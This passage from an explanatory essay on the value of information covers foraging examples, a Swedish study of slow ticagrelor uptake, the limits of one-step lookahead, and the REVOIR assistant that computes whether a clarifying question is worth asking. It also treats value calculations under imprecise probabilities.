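| Scent always correct | 4 | 10 |

A perfect scent alone would gain the animal 2 units and better use of the present scent would gain it 3, but both together would gain it 8. An analyst who assumed that the animal used scent optimally would value the perfect scent at 5 units, because an optimiser's payoff would rise from 5 to 10. Health economists call the 2 units the realisable value, which is what better information is worth if practice does not change.

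That figure is too low if better information also changes behaviour. The animal might enter more readily if the scent were never wrong, just as a convincing trial can persuade doctors to prescribe a drug. Heggie and colleagues describe later methods that let uptake depend on the strength of the evidence or on experts' forecasts. In one study, including such forecasts significantly changed the estimated value of further research.

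A Swedish case shows how much a slow change in practice can matter. Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues (2020), in *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation*, studied the uptake of ticagrelor, a drug that helps to prevent further heart attacks. They calculated the loss per eligible patient as

(1 − share of patients who receive the drug) × net benefit of the drug

They put the net benefit at 0.117 quality-adjusted life years, or about six weeks in full health, after allowing for the extra cost. Sweden lost 2,941 such years between 2011 and 2015 compared with immediate use in all eligible patients. Of this loss, 44% came from the delay before doctors started using the drug, 22% from the slow rise in use after that, and 34% from use levelling off at 79% of eligible patients, although one region reached 94%. A further trial would have reduced this loss only if it had changed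 what doctors prescribed.

The estimate for delay probably overstates how slow doctors were. It covers all of 2011, but the Swedish authorities agreed to pay for the drug only in June and added it to the national guidelines in December. The total is also an upper limit on what a campaign to speed up adoption could have achieved, before subtracting the campaign's cost.

### Simple rules for when to look

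A designer can use the exact value to write a rule that an agent then follows without calculating anything. Suppose the animal can give up 3 units to learn for certain whether a patch is rich. If the probability that it is rich is p, looking and then entering only rich patches gains 20p before subtracting the 3 units. Without looking, the animal gains 0 by staying out or 50p − 30 by going in. Looking is worth 20p when p is below 0.6 and 30(1 − p) when p is above 0.6. This value is highest, at 12, when p is 0.6, where the animal would otherwise be indifferent between entering and staying out.

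The look is worth taking when p is between 0.15 and 0.9. If 10% of marsh patches, 50% of grassland patches and 95% of woodland patches are rich, the calculation reduces to a rule: stay out of marsh patches, look before entering grassland patches and enter woodland patches without looking. According to *Using social values in the prioritization of research*, ecologists have used the value of perfect information in a similar way, to design monitoring programmes and to decide when to stop monitoring and act.

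Such a rule works only while the payoffs and frequencies stay roughly as they were when the designer wrote it. If predators left and a poor patch then meant a loss of only 5 units, looking would be worthwhile only when p was between 0.15 and 0.4. An animal that still looked first in grassland would give up 3 units for information worth 2.5. The designer could reduce this risk by stating when the rule should be recalculated.

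### Looking one step ahead

The rule for grassland assumes a single look. When several observations are possible, designers often keep this simplification and use one-step lookahead, which values each observation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) notes that this estimate leaves out the value of later measurements. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) points out that the procedure is inconsistent with its own assumption, because in practice the agent repeats the calculation after each observation.

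An agent that looks only one step ahead misses observations that are useful only together. In an example by Krause and Guestrin, an agent must label an item as one of two equally likely kinds. It gains 1 for a correct label, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets 0 if it gives no label. Two independent tests are each right three quarters of the time. If the agent runs only one test and follows it, it expects 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0, so the test is worth nothing. If it runs both and gives a label only when they agree, it expects 9/16 × 1 − 1/16 × 3 = 0.375. If each test costs 0.1, the pair is worth buying, but an agent that looks one step ahead will never buy the first. The limit on ride times in Ask2Decide was a practical case of this problem.

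Heckerman and colleagues propose a partial remedy for cases where no single test is worth its cost. The agent ranks the tests by their individual value minus cost, then calculates the value of the top two together, the top three and so on. If any of these groups is worth its cost, the agent runs the top test and starts again. With 30 tests, it considers 30 groups instead of about a billion. For large groups, the method approximates the combined strength of the evidence by a normal distribution, so the agent need not go through every combination of results.

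In the labelling example, this procedure finds the useful pair of tests, but it could miss them if the agent also had ten irrelevant tests that cost 0.05 each. The irrelevant tests would rank above the useful ones because they cost less, so any group that included the useful pair would also include all ten. It would cost 0.7 in total, more than the 0.375 it is worth.

The loss from one-step lookahead depends on the problem. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which one-step lookahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. A designer can check for this loss on a small scale by computing the value of each pair of observations as well as each observation alone.

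### Agents that calculate what a question is worth

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, an assistant that uses the value of information to decide whether to ask the user a question. When a request is ambiguous, a language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then proposes questions and simulates how a user with each meaning would answer. For each simulated answer, it updates its scores, drafts a response and estimates how good that response would be. The assistant asks its best question if the average estimated quality, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the estimated quality of responding immediately.

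One request in the experiments was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. Suppose the assistant assigns a 70% probability to the user meaning the 1947 film, and that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering immediately for the 1947 film has an expected value of 0.7. Asking which film the user means guarantees a right answer, so it is worthwhile if the inconvenience of asking subtracts less than 0.3.

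If the user can correct a wrong answer, the comparison changes. Suppose a question and a correction each reduce utility by 0.1. Asking first is worth 0.9, while answering and waiting for a correction is worth 0.97, because only 30% of users will need one. The assistant should therefore answer first, provided a wrong answer does no lasting damage.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous factual questions. The same language model played the user and graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. "Requests" counts the assistant's questions plus the user's corrections. The word budgets set how long messages can be before they are penalised for length.

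| How the assistant decided | Score, no corrections | Requests | Score, corrections allowed | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered directly | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Reasoned freely about what to do | 0.541 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| Asked until its uncertainty was low | 0.522 | 3.9 | 0.541 | 11.9 |
| Information gain minus cost, small word budget | 0.526 | 2.0 | 0.560 | 3.6 |
| REVOIR, small word budget | 0.537 | 1.9 | 0.564 | 2.2 |
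| Information gain minus cost, large word budget | 0.536 | 9.1 | 0.556 | 10.2 |
| REVOIR, large word budget | 0.553 | 5.6 | 0.562 | 3.9 |

An assistant that rephrased the correct answer it was given scored only 0.619, which left little room for improvement. REVOIR scored close to the assistant that reasoned freely, and its main advantage was that it needed fewer requests. When users could make corrections, REVOIR needed fewer requests in total at every budget except the smallest, while the other methods needed more.

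The second test used a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to cook for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but with an eleventh as many questions. Some of REVOIR's lead over the trained model therefore came from the examples.

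More reasoning did not have the same effect as calculating the value of a question. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned freely at higher levels of effort, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly.

In one result, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly, with some reasoning, than every method that asked questions. It wrote long answers that covered several meanings of an ambiguous question, such as the actors in four versions of the film, and the grading did not penalise length. If an answer works for every likely meaning, finding out which one the user has in mind is worth almost nothing. It might be worth more to a user who wanted one name, and a value calculation could account for this by including the effort of reading.

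REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Its tests also used simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulation with nine people, who agreed with the simulated user on whether an answer would satisfy the user in 72 of 89 conversations. In the 57 cases where people preferred one of two answers, the automatic grader agreed with them 41 times. REVOIR's advantages mostly persisted when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of the questions.

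Some assistants must also decide whether to speak before anyone asks them for anything. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat staying silent, asking, offering help and acting as options in a single decision. Silence can be worth more than a question if the user's next step is likely to reveal the answer without an interruption. They use this framework to analyse assistants and do not assume that existing ones explicitly solve the decision problem. They also keep permission out of the calculation, so an assistant may not infer permission from the user's behaviour, however valuable an action seems.

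### Whose probabilities to use

REVOIR simulates its own response to each answer, so it estimates something closer to the realised value than to the exact one. But the estimate depends on its own probabilities, which can be wrong. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to the user meaning the 1947 film, when only 70% of such users do. It then estimates that a question would gain 0.05 and does not ask it if the penalty for asking is 0.1, although the question would really gain 0.3. The developer could find this error by checking how often users meant the interpretation that the assistant had rated at 95%.

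Which probabilities to use depends on what we want to know. An agent's own beliefs, if it has any, help to predict what it will look at. The frequencies that its ancestors encountered, or that its training data contained, help to predict which rule it follows. What it gains depends on the frequencies in its current environment. If rich patches are much rarer where an animal lives than where its inherited rule evolved, a scent that helped its ancestors may leave it worse off. Whitmeyer's overreactor is another reason to keep these probabilities separate, because it gains according to its own beliefs but actually loses.

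Often nobody knows the current frequencies precisely. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, considers an analyst who can only narrow the probabilities down to a set, perhaps because two sound reviews of the evidence disagree. The analyst can calculate the exact value of information for every probability in the set and report the range.

Suppose that somewhere between 30% and 70% of patches are rich and that the scent is 80% accurate. The scent is worth 0.6 to an optimiser if 30% are rich and 4.4 if 70% are, but its value peaks at 7.2 when 60% are, where the optimiser would be indifferent without it. Checking only the two extremes would therefore miss the highest value. In Iskandar's health example, the value of perfect information was at most £349 under any single candidate probability distribution, but £514 under a mixture of them.

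The range shows whether the uncertainty matters for the decision. If sniffing uses 0.5 units, it is worthwhile for the optimiser anywhere in the range, but if it uses 3, it is worthwhile only if at least 41% of patches are rich, so it would help to estimate that share first. For an animal that follows the rule and otherwise stays out, the range is wider, from 0.6 to 9.4, because staying out is a poor default where 70% of patches are rich.

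Iskandar contrasts this range with the value of information to someone who follows a stated rule for acting under such uncertainty. One cautious rule is to choose the action with the best worst-case expected payoff. Suppose a person must bet on one of two outcomes, gains 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong, and has no idea how likely each outcome is. For any single probability, learning the outcome in advance is worth between 0 and 1. But without that information, either bet has a worst-case expected payoff of -1, and with it the person is sure to gain 1. Under the cautious rule, the information is therefore worth 2, more than under any single probability.

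The two bets have their worst cases under opposite probabilities, and no single probability could make both bad. If the person could choose a bet by tossing a coin, their worst-case expected payoff without information would rise from −1 to 0, and the information would be worth only 1. Anyone who reports a value calculated with a cautious rule should therefore state the rule and list the actions it allows.
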